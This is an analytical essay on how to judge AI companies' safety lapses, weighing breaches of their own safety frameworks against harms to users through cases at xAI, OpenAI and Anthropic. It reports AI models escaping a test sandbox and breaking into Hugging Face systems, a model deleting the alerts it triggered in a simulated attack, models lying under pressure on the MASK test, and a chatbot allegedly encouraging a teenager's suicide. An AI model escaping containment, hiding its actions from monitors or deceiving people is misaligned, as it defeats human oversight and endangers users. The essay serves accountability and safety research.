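# Procedural Breaches and Realized Harms in Judging AI Companies' Safety Lapses

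## Broken rules, harmed users and the cases where they come apart

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and which safeguards each result requires. The dangers are mostly extreme, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that slip out of human control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and trace AI laws in California, New York and the European Union partly to the same approach.

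The basic device is a conditional promise. If a model proves able to do something dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company must put stricter safeguards in place against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic (2026) calls these promises if-then commitments. The company writes the rule, runs the test and decides what the result means. Interpreting the results has been harder than Anthropic expected. Its models have come close to the thresholds, and the company could not tell whether they had crossed them. In those cases it applied the stricter safeguards anyway.

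A safety procedure is any specific step that a developer has bound itself to take, such as a test, a deadline, a safeguard or a disclosure. A procedural breach is a failure to carry out one's own safety procedure, whether or not anyone comes to harm. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. It also added a roadmap of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments, and dropped an earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Missing a roadmap goal would embarrass the company but would not be a procedural breach, and neither would failing to pause as it had once promised.

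Realized harm is damage to people, property, rights or the environment that has already happened and that an AI system at least partly caused. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give their editors a but-for test, which asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If not, they treat the system as implicated, but they warn that this does not mean the developer acted unlawfully.

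An outsider rating a developer can look for broken rules or harmed users. Broken rules are convenient because the developer set the standard itself, so the rater doesn't first have to decide how safe is safe enough, and because they can come to light before anybody gets hurt. Harm to users is what the rules exist to prevent. Scorecards, such as AI Lab Watch or the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), are published gradings of developers' safety practices. Incident trackers, such as the AI Incident Database or the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, are public databases of harmful or nearly harmful events involving AI.

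The choice between judging companies by broken rules and judging them by harmed users matters more because the two often don't occur together. This is partly because the frameworks cover a narrow range of dangers. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (2025), built its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 around malicious use and loss of control. Within malicious use, it paid particular attention to requests that could lead to more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Its December framework, written to comply with Californian law, kept the same two categories (xAI, 2025). The Future of Life Institute notes that a growing number of families have brought wrongful-death suits alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed a user's self-harm. A company could comply fully with a framework like xAI's and still lose such a suit.

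### The four combinations

Setting breach against harm gives a table with four cells.

| | Realized harm | No known harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedural breach** | OpenAI's models escape a test and break into Hugging Face (July 2026) | xAI releases Grok Code Fast 1 above its own dishonesty limit (August 2025) |
| **No known breach** | OpenAI closes a user's account but does not tell the police; the user later kills eight people in Tumbler Ridge (February 2026) | Anthropic switches on stricter safeguards as a precaution (May 2025) |

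Models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and compromised live systems at Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The case belongs in the breach row if isolation is seen as a step OpenAI owed, and in the row below if the sandbox is seen as equipment that failed.

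xAI had promised to deploy only models that lie on fewer than half the questions of an honesty test called MASK. Six days later, in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), it gave the new coding model's rate as 71.9% and explained that this raised no serious concern, since it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. No one appears to have traced a harm to the release.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, by contrast, harm followed a decision that OpenAI said was consistent with its rules. In June 2025 OpenAI shut down a ChatGPT account after an automated system and then human reviewers examined it. OpenAI wrote in a letter to a Canadian minister that it had not seen credible and imminent planning that met its threshold for going to the police. Eight months later the account's owner carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

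It is hard to identify with confidence cases that involved neither a breach nor harm. Anthropic's May 2025 decision to activate stronger safeguards, described in *Activating ASL3 Protections*, looked like a clear example for more than a year. Then, in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the new filters against bioweapon help had not run on its contractors' conversations until that April. If Anthropic's policy commitment covered those conversations, the case belongs among the breaches without harm. Most of what developers do presumably involves neither a breach nor harm, but uneventful compliance leaves little public record.

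Suppose a breach and a harm each count at least somewhat against a developer, with weights *b* and *h* above zero. A case with both scores *b* + *h*, a breach alone scores *b*, a harm alone scores *h*, and a case with neither scores 0. Five of the six possible comparisons between these cases have the same result whatever the weights are, because both together are worse than either alone, and either alone is worse than neither. The relative weights matter only when comparing a breach without harm to a harm without breach.

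Almost everybody would rank eight deaths as worse than one bad score on an honesty test, but we learn little from that about how breaches compare with harms in general, because the two cases differ so much in severity. The comparison is harder when the cases are similarly grave, for instance when one company leaves a weapons safeguard off for a year and nothing happens, while another company's compliant product injures a handful of people. Even then, a rater can count the injuries but has to estimate the harm that the harmless breach risked.

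### No harm, no harm found, nobody looked

People use "no harm" to make three different claims. The first is that no harm occurred. The second is that someone searched and found none, a finding only as reliable as the search. The third and weakest is that nobody has noticed any harm, which may be true only because nobody looked.

A reviewer can find no harm in a large sample of conversations even when many others were harmful. Suppose the reviewer reads *n* conversations picked at random and finds nothing wrong. If a fraction *p* of all conversations were harmful, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so the result rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3/*n*. Three thousand clean conversations are therefore consistent with a rate of one in a thousand, which would mean a thousand harmful conversations in a million. The million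 is the exposure, the amount of use over which harm could have occurred, and calculating a rate from a count of harms, even a count of zero, requires it.

While Anthropic's filters were off for contractors, logging was also off and no reviewer saw the traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a later search of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse, which moved the case from the weakest claim to the middle one. Anthropic ran a model over everything the contractors had typed, so sampling error is not a concern, but the model may have missed some misuse.

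Members of Congress have pressed the same point about the cyber tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked the company what period, models and kinds of test its review of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether the three incidents it found were the only ones.

"No breach" is just as ambiguous, and it may also mean that there was no rule to break. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has no published safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute, so it cannot violate one. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, ran into this problem when he compiled a list of companies' lapses in integrity. In a comment on *New page integrity*, he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had more entries partly because they talk more and commit to more. He knew of no entries for xAI, leaving aside Musk's personal affairs, because the company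 never talked about safety, and he told readers not to infer that it was trustworthy. xAI later published its framework and broke it within a week.

### The company's rule and the law

A developer can break its own rules without breaking the law, and vice versa. The MASK limit had no exception for coding models, as Stein-Perlman pointed out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, so releasing Grok Code Fast 1 violated the plain wording of xAI's policy. But California did not yet have a law requiring AI companies to follow such policies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one, SB 53, about a month later. It requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies, as Drew (2025) noted when reporting the violation in The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. A similar release today might violate both the company's policy and the law. Anthropic has separate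 frameworks for the two, with the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary framework and the Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties.

In the Tumbler Ridge shooting, people were harmed even though OpenAI says its staff followed procedure. By its account, they applied the company's threshold and the conversations fell short of it. Moon (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, that the province had sued over the company's failure to notify the authorities. Victims, relatives and school staff had already filed dozens of suits. The Korean lawyer 정 (2026) points out in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* that the threshold is the company's internal standard, and that falling short of it does not mean OpenAI had no legal duty to report. The court has to decide whether the company's standard was as demanding as the law's.

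Even the "no breach" label is disputed. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police, but that management chose only to close the account. OpenAI denies that a particular executive took part in the decision. Nobody has proved either version or established whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack.

### What the weight is for

Whether a breach without harm should count more against a developer than a harm without a breach depends on the purpose of the judgment. There are at least three purposes: assigning blame, forecasting harm, and giving the developer a public grade.

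Blame depends on what a developer knew and could have done. The usual risk is outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the people deciding knew at the time. On this view, the most important evidence in the Tumbler Ridge case is what the reviewers saw in June 2025. In the Hugging Face case, it matters that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks beforehand, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Others hold that blame should also depend on the damage done, since somebody has to answer to the victims.

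A forecaster looks for the facts about a developer that best predict future harm, regardless of fault, so an innocent mistake may be as informative as a reckless one. When Anthropic found its contractor gap, it concluded that similar gaps it did not know about had become more likely. That forecast would hold even if no individual had done anything wrong. Breaches are candidates for what safety engineers call leading indicators, which are measured before harm occurs in order to predict it. Counts of injuries or deaths are lagging indicators, because they record harm only afterwards, but they can still help prevent future harm. The AI Incident Database collects past harms to make similar ones less likely, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds uses such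 as evaluating safeguards and estimating risks for insurers. Whether breaches predict harm better than past harms do is an empirical question.

Public grades can also change how companies behave. Marking developers down for broken promises gives them a reason to promise less, and marking them down for harms that come to light gives them a reason not to look for harms. The law may also discourage looking. The Korean column describes a paradox in which a company that screens its users' conversations can bear more responsibility than one that never looks. A grade also combines unlike things into one letter. The Future of Life Institute has seven reviewers grade each company on several domains, including safety frameworks and current harms, with weights at their own discretion, and then averages the results. Stein-Perlman, introducing AI Lab Watch's numbers in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies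 on safety*, wrote that he didn't feel great about them and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information.

A person could consistently hold that OpenAI bears more blame over Tumbler Ridge than xAI does over Grok Code Fast 1, but that xAI's lapse is a worse sign for the future. They could also hold that a public grade should show both judgments side by side without combining them into one score.

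## Kinds of procedural breach and how serious each is

A breach of a safety procedure is as serious as the harm the procedure would have prevented, which is sometimes almost none. A developer can miss a deadline, skip a test or run a weak one, release a model that exceeds a limit, leave out a safeguard, or withhold something it had promised to publish. A company that weakens its own policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause, has not committed a breach, though the public may lose as much protection as it would from one.

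### What a breach takes away

Developers test on a schedule because their models keep getting more capable between tests, so a late test gives a model longer to become dangerous without the company noticing. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It found that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ran out, according to the passage quoted in ConductAtlas' *Self-Reported RSP Compliance Gaps* (2026). Anthropic judged that this and the other lapses posed minimal risk. It was surely right about the three days, which lengthened the interval by roughly 3%.

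The other lapses deserve more attention. Anthropic had run some evaluations without basic techniques for eliciting a model's full ability. These include best-of-N, which gives the model several attempts at a task and keeps the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to reason step by step before answering. Leaving them out can make a model look much weaker than it is. If a model succeeds at a task on one attempt in five, ten independent attempts will produce at least one success about 89% of the time, and somebody misusing the model can try as often as they like. A weak test may even be worse than no test, because it falsely reassures the company.

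Anthropic also admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish a sixfold buffer mentioned in the old policy. The buffer was meant to keep a model that passed one test from reaching the danger threshold before the next. So in that domain Anthropic couldn't point to a margin that would have made a short delay harmless.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company skipped a test. Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, describes a case at Google in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Google had committed to new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.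 A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model still applied, and later added that Google had run further ones before launch. If so, Google tested the update but didn't publish the results.

Setting a limit lets a company decide which score should stop a release while it has no finished product or launch date to defend. If the company exceeds the limit and releases anyway, it has remade that decision when it has a strong incentive to launch. How much the public loses depends on whether the score was related to danger.

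Leaving out a safeguard is the most direct kind of breach. A company may have tested its model well and know how dangerous it is, yet still fail to apply the safeguard, as when Anthropic's weapons filters did not run on its contractors' conversations. Other barriers may still prevent harm, but the company did not plan to rely on them.

When a developer withholds a publication, outsiders lose the means to check its work, even though the model is no more dangerous that day. The company runs and interprets its own tests, so publication is often how anyone learns of its other breaches. The Midas Project made an allegation of this kind in September 2026, reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53, undertaking to assign every new model a risk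 tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. It then released three models without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law and that its older Preparedness Framework, under which it did publish evaluations, remained the foundation of its approach. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, so outsiders had no rating for the danger they were most worried about that summer.

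### A limit on lying

MASK, the test behind xAI's limit of "less than 1 out of 2", is a set of questions designed to distinguish lying from being wrong. The tester first asks each question in a way that pressures the model to answer falsely. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant trying to attract visitors to the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks the same question neutrally to find out what the model believes. If the model has a consistent belief and its answer under pressure explicitly contradicts it, the answer counts as a lie. If the model sincerely believed the zoo had mammoths, saying so would be a mistake rather than a lie.

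The rate is the number of lies divided by the total number of questions, including those on which the model refused, dodged or had no settled belief, so the limit is looser than it sounds. Grok 2, an earlier xAI model, lied on 63% of the questions, answered honestly on 14% and did neither on the other 23%. When it took a clear position, it lied about 82% of the time. Under xAI's rule, a model could lie on 49% of the questions, evade 40%, answer 11% honestly and still pass.

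xAI thought its training might partly explain Grok Code Fast 1's 71.9%, since it had taught the model to answer any request that did not show clear intent to do something prohibited. It argued that the model posed a low risk because it was weaker than Grok 4 at tasks such as hacking and biology, but the limit had no exception for weaker models. Its other excuse, that this was a coding model, sat badly with the same document, in which xAI explained that it had run nearly all of Grok 4's safety tests on the model precisely because people could use it as a general chatbot. xAI gave the score without mentioning the limit, and Stein-Perlman told The Information that the company was trying to break its policy "quietly".

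This breach is very clear, but it seems to have done the public almost no harm. xAI used MASK to guard against loss of control, where the main fear is a model that hides its own goals. MASK mostly measures whether a model will lie when someone else gives it a reason to. Stein-Perlman argued that this kind of lying has little to do with hiding goals. A model with hidden goals would have every reason to behave honestly when it suspected a test, and a question about mammoths at a zoo looks very much like a test. He also pointed out that the score would become less informative if xAI trained its models to lower it. He concluded that complying with xAI's thresholds would provide little evidence of safety.

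If xAI had obeyed the rule, it could have trained the model until it lied on 49% of the questions and released it a few weeks later. Something like this may have happened with a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49% by Gallagher's account. The delay probably wouldn't have made the world noticeably safer. A breach does only as much damage as the rule would have prevented, however clear the rule was or however brazenly the company broke it, though the breach may still reveal a lot about the company.

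xAI's framework had another limit that may have mattered more. It required models to answer fewer than one in twenty "restricted queries", meaning requests for help with things like weapons. Grok Code Fast 1 answered none of the harmful requests in xAI's own set, but scored 17% on AgentHarm, a test of whether a model will carry out malicious tasks with several steps. xAI did not say whether the model had met the limit, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it broke a second rule.

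### A disputed clause at OpenAI

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), High means that a model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks. A table in the framework lists what the company must do for such a model, including requiring safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against a model that works against its developer, rather than against a user who misuses it.

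OpenAI's safeguards did not meet the required standard. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, which can't stop a model in the act. OpenAI accepted that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it must show that its protections suffice, but it denied that it owed one. It wrote that it had recently realized the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

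*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that within days the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the violation embarrassing because the law demands so little: a company may adopt any plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance, saying that proxy tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

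The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's column describing the risk, but not in the column listing the safeguards, which contains no such condition. OpenAI can argue that the two columns should be read together. Elsewhere in the framework, it commits to choosing safeguards by working out how the risk could arise in a particular deployment, and a model that can't act alone for long may not pose this risk. The framework also lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims that could show that a misaligned model is safe.

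But OpenAI would have to support that claim with evidence, and by its own account it had no robust test of long-range autonomy. Its reading also makes the clause nearly redundant, because a separate table already calls for a misalignment report on any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High capability. In April 2025, well before the dispute, Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. After the release, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous, according to Gallagher. The text favors the critics, though OpenAI's reading is not absurd.

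OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached High in cybersecurity, but assumed that it did because it couldn't rule this out. It couldn't properly measure long-range autonomy either, but there it assumed that the model fell short, though some of its own evidence suggested otherwise. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated attacks, and US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. In one simulation that called for evading detection, the model found a key in a log and used it to delete the alerts it had set off. More reassuringly, the outside testers Apollo Research found that the model rarely deceived anyone covertly.

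There appears to have been no public ruling on the February allegation. The state attorney general's office would not say at the time whether it was investigating. The question came up again in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (2026), Johnston argued that the models responsible clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. Their escape shows that the risk described in the disputed row, a model getting past its sandbox, was real. But these were later models than GPT-5.3-Codex, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI misjudged that model in February.

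The attorney general did act on that incident, opening a formal investigation in August and serving a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 the state sued OpenAI, accusing it of stonewalling the state's investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). It sued under its unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). The court has not yet ruled on these allegations, and even a win for the state might not settle what the clause required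 in February.

### When a release becomes public

Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model was so much more capable than the company's earlier models, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic had begun using an early version internally on February 24, 2026, the day it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. On April 7, it announced the model and published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which discusses the danger that the model might act against Anthropic's wishes.

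The LessWrong post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argued that this discussion came too late. The policy required one "when we publicly deploy a model that we determine is significantly more capable" than those in the latest risk report. When it announced Mythos, Anthropic said that many of its partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose systems make up a good part of the internet. Anthropic also gave access to more than forty other organizations, and in the model's system card it cited the public deployment clause as its reason for publishing the analysis. The post's author saw no principled reason to count access for the other organizations as public but not access for the launch partners.

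The post also discussed a second clause, which gave Anthropic 30 days to publish after determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public ones. Counting from February 24, the deadline could have fallen as early as March 25, thirteen days before Anthropic published. But the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes the determination, and the policy set no deadline for making it. Anthropic described the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may or may not count as significant. The author thought Anthropic had probably breached the first clause and called the second unclear.

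Readers disagreed. One replied that "public deployment" naturally means a deployment that members of the public can use, and that the passage in the system card might be left over from an earlier draft. Another objected that this reading left the policy with no category for a model that had left the company without reaching the public. A third wrote that a company should stop making ambiguous commitments if it doesn't want people to hold it to ones it never intended. Anthropic does not appear to have answered the post publicly.

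If the author is right, outsiders went without Anthropic's risk analysis for a few weeks while large companies used the model, which is a modest loss. The author agreed that the details hardly matter for the largest risks, except as a sign of whether Anthropic can follow a checklist.

### What makes a breach grave

If following a procedure would have lowered the chance of serious harm by a small amount *r* each day, and the company neglects it for *t* days, the added risk is about *r* × *t*. For Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024, *t* was tiny. xAI's breach may have lasted as long as people used the model, but *r* was close to zero, so the added risk was too. For OpenAI's missing safeguard, both *r* and *t* could have been significant. Nobody can put a number on *r* in any of these cases, but a rough sense of its size may be enough to compare them.

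Intent, concealment, repetition and the clarity of the rule matter mainly for assigning blame and guessing what the company will do next. xAI already had the test result when it released the model, which is worse than losing track of a date. Concealment can also add to the risk directly, because outsiders can't press a company to fix a problem they don't know about. A repeated breach suggests a problem with how the company works, while a single one might be bad luck.

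| Case | Protection lost | Duration | Intent | Concealment | Repetition | Clarity of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluations, 2024 | Little from the delay, more from weak tests | Three days for the delay; unknown for the tests | Probably oversight | None; Anthropic reported itself | Several lapses in one review | Clear on the deadline |
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, 2025 | Almost none | From release onward | Knowing | Partial; xAI gave the score but not the limit | No second breach shown; a later model just passed | Very clear |
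| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Potentially large | Possibly months | Knew of the gap, denied the duty | Little; OpenAI described the gap | Further allegations in July and September | Fairly clear, but disputed |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos, 2026 | Modest | Up to several weeks | Unknown | Little; Anthropic mentioned the early access | Two clauses in question, one release | Unclear |

OpenAI's case may be the most serious, though it is less certain than in xAI's case that a breach occurred. If the critics are right, OpenAI lacked a protection against one of the dangers its framework was written to prevent. Someone who cared only about keeping promises would put xAI first, because it knowingly broke a clear rule within a week of publishing it. Anthropic's three-day delay in testing would come last on almost any ranking, but the weakness of its tests should count for more than the delay.

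Clarity is the hardest of these factors to weigh, because the company that benefits from a vague rule also wrote it. An honest misreading deserves some leniency, but if vagueness always excused a breach, developers would have a reason to write vague rules. Courts face a similar problem with contracts, and often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. The same principle would count against OpenAI, which noticed the ambiguity just as its first High cyber model was due to trigger the clause, and against Anthropic, whose policy depended on public deployment but did not define it.

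## Harm to users when the developer followed its procedure

Harm despite compliance is realized harm from a system whose developer broke none of its own safety procedures. It can happen when no rule addresses the harm, or when a rule addresses it but is too weak to prevent it. Critics say the threshold OpenAI applied before the Tumbler Ridge shooting was too weak. Such harm can also happen when the developer foresees a risk and accepts it because it thinks the product is worth the risk.

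xAI's December 2025 framework allows that the benefits of a release may outweigh the dangers identified in testing. If xAI approved a model on those grounds and someone got hurt, it would still have followed its policy.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a company never thought of a danger or discussed it and accepted the risk, because its published framework would omit the danger either way. Only internal records or staff testimony could show which happened, and those tend to come out in lawsuits.

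### The Grok images

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owned. Users could ask it to alter a photo, and it posted the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children, and requests surged on December 31, after Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. According to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

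Several groups estimated how many of these were sexualized. The New York Times (Conger and colleagues) ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the full set, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 as sexualized images of men, women or children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That extrapolates to about three million in eleven days. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covered more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them.

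None of these is a count of victims. The Center's definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's own bikini picture would qualify. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the Center also did not examine the prompts or the original photos, or determine whether the people shown had consented. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children rests on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and there may also be doubt about who is a child. The scale was still very large. If only a tenth of the Times's 1.8 million images showed real women who had not agreed to them, that would be 180,000 in nine days, compared with the 43,000 videos that one of the largest deepfake forums hosted at its peak.

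On January 8, X restricted image creation to paying users, and about a week later it barred Grok's account from showing real people in revealing clothing. Neither limit applied to Grok's own app or website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the problem persisted. Reuters found that Grok would still sexualize pictures of people when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

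TechSpot reported that France, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil were among the countries that opened investigations. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began one on January 12 under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess and limit the risk that users will encounter illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and has not yet made a finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

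The investigation leaves out xAI, as MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026) explains. The Act covers services on which users share content with each other but not illegal images that a chatbot makes for one person in private, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, so British law also had a gap.

### Whether xAI complied

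xAI had updated its framework on December 30, one day before the surge. The document never mentions sexual images. Its two numerical limits concern lying and help with dangerous biology and chemistry. It pays special attention to what California's law calls catastrophic risk, meaning an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage to property, through routes such as weapons and cyberattacks. No number of undressed photos would add up to that. xAI seems to have complied with its limits as far as this harm goes, because they had nothing to do with it.

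But a broader rule in the same document committed xAI to train and instruct its public models to refuse requests that show clear intent to commit a crime "which poses risks of severe harm to others". Making sexualized images of children is a crime in Britain and the United States, and it clearly harms them. On this reading, the rule covered at least the worst of the images. It is unclear whether xAI broke it, because xAI promised to train and instruct its models to refuse, not that they would always do so, and outsiders don't know what training the image feature got.

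xAI also wrote that it watches how the public uses Grok on X and responds rapidly to risks "such as the kind contemplated herein". Millions of images went up before X brought in its first limit. A critic could call that a breach, and xAI could answer that the promise covered only the risks in the framework. By January 3 Grok's account had posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", as Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported. A chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its developer knew. If it was accurate, though, safeguards existed and failed, and the rule was weak rather than missing.

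There are also signs that xAI accepted the risk. The previous August, according to TechSpot, it had introduced a "Spicy Mode" designed to produce sexual content. The OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls*, a machine-written entry that classes the images as an incident, says former employees have criticized the company for weakening its safety measures, reportedly with Musk's encouragement. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, an engineer who left in September 2025, says in a lawsuit that he lost his job after pressing for stronger safeguards. But the warnings eWeek describes were about discrimination and weapons, and no court has tested his claims. The claim that xAI accepted the risk therefore still rests mostly on inference, although the gap itself is well documented.

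### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) they allege that over several months ChatGPT discussed methods with him, urged him to keep his intentions from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. They blame features of the model, GPT-4o, that they say OpenAI designed to create emotional dependence, including its memory for personal details, humanlike manner, tendency to affirm whatever the user feels, and constant prompting to keep talking.

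The parents also say that OpenAI put engagement ahead of suicide prevention and rushed the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, overruling people who recommended a delay for safety reasons and compressing its tests "in violation of established protocols". In October 2025 they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice loosened its written instructions on self-harm before Adam's death. They say it replaced a rule that told the model to refuse such conversations with one that told it to stay in them. If so, OpenAI may have complied with a weak rule that had replaced a stronger one.

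OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the death. It said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reported. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this "disturbing" and said that Adam had used ChatGPT as OpenAI had programmed it to act, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

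The hundred referrals are OpenAI's best evidence that its safeguard worked as intended, but they are also fairly good evidence that the safeguard was too weak. If the software detected danger more than 100 times and the conversation continued each time, OpenAI had many chances to do more. After the family sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents when ChatGPT detects signs that a teenager may be in distress.

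OpenAI's Preparedness Framework didn't cover any of this. The version in force when OpenAI released GPT-4o tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, autonomy and persuasion. Persuasion came closest, but it concerned a model's power to change people's beliefs. The framework allowed the release of models rated medium or lower, and OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium. Four days after Adam's death, OpenAI published a new version that no longer tracked persuasion. OpenAI's rules about self-harm were in the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, and the parents argue that OpenAI wrote those rules to prevent exactly what happened to their son.

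Whether OpenAI complied depends on which rules one means. It probably stayed within its framework's thresholds. If the parents prove that it cut short the testing its protocols required, this is no longer a case of harm despite compliance, but the breach still might have had little to do with the death. Tests of whether a model can help build a weapon wouldn't show how it treats a despairing teenager over several months. The breach could explain the harm only if the skipped testing could have caught the problem.

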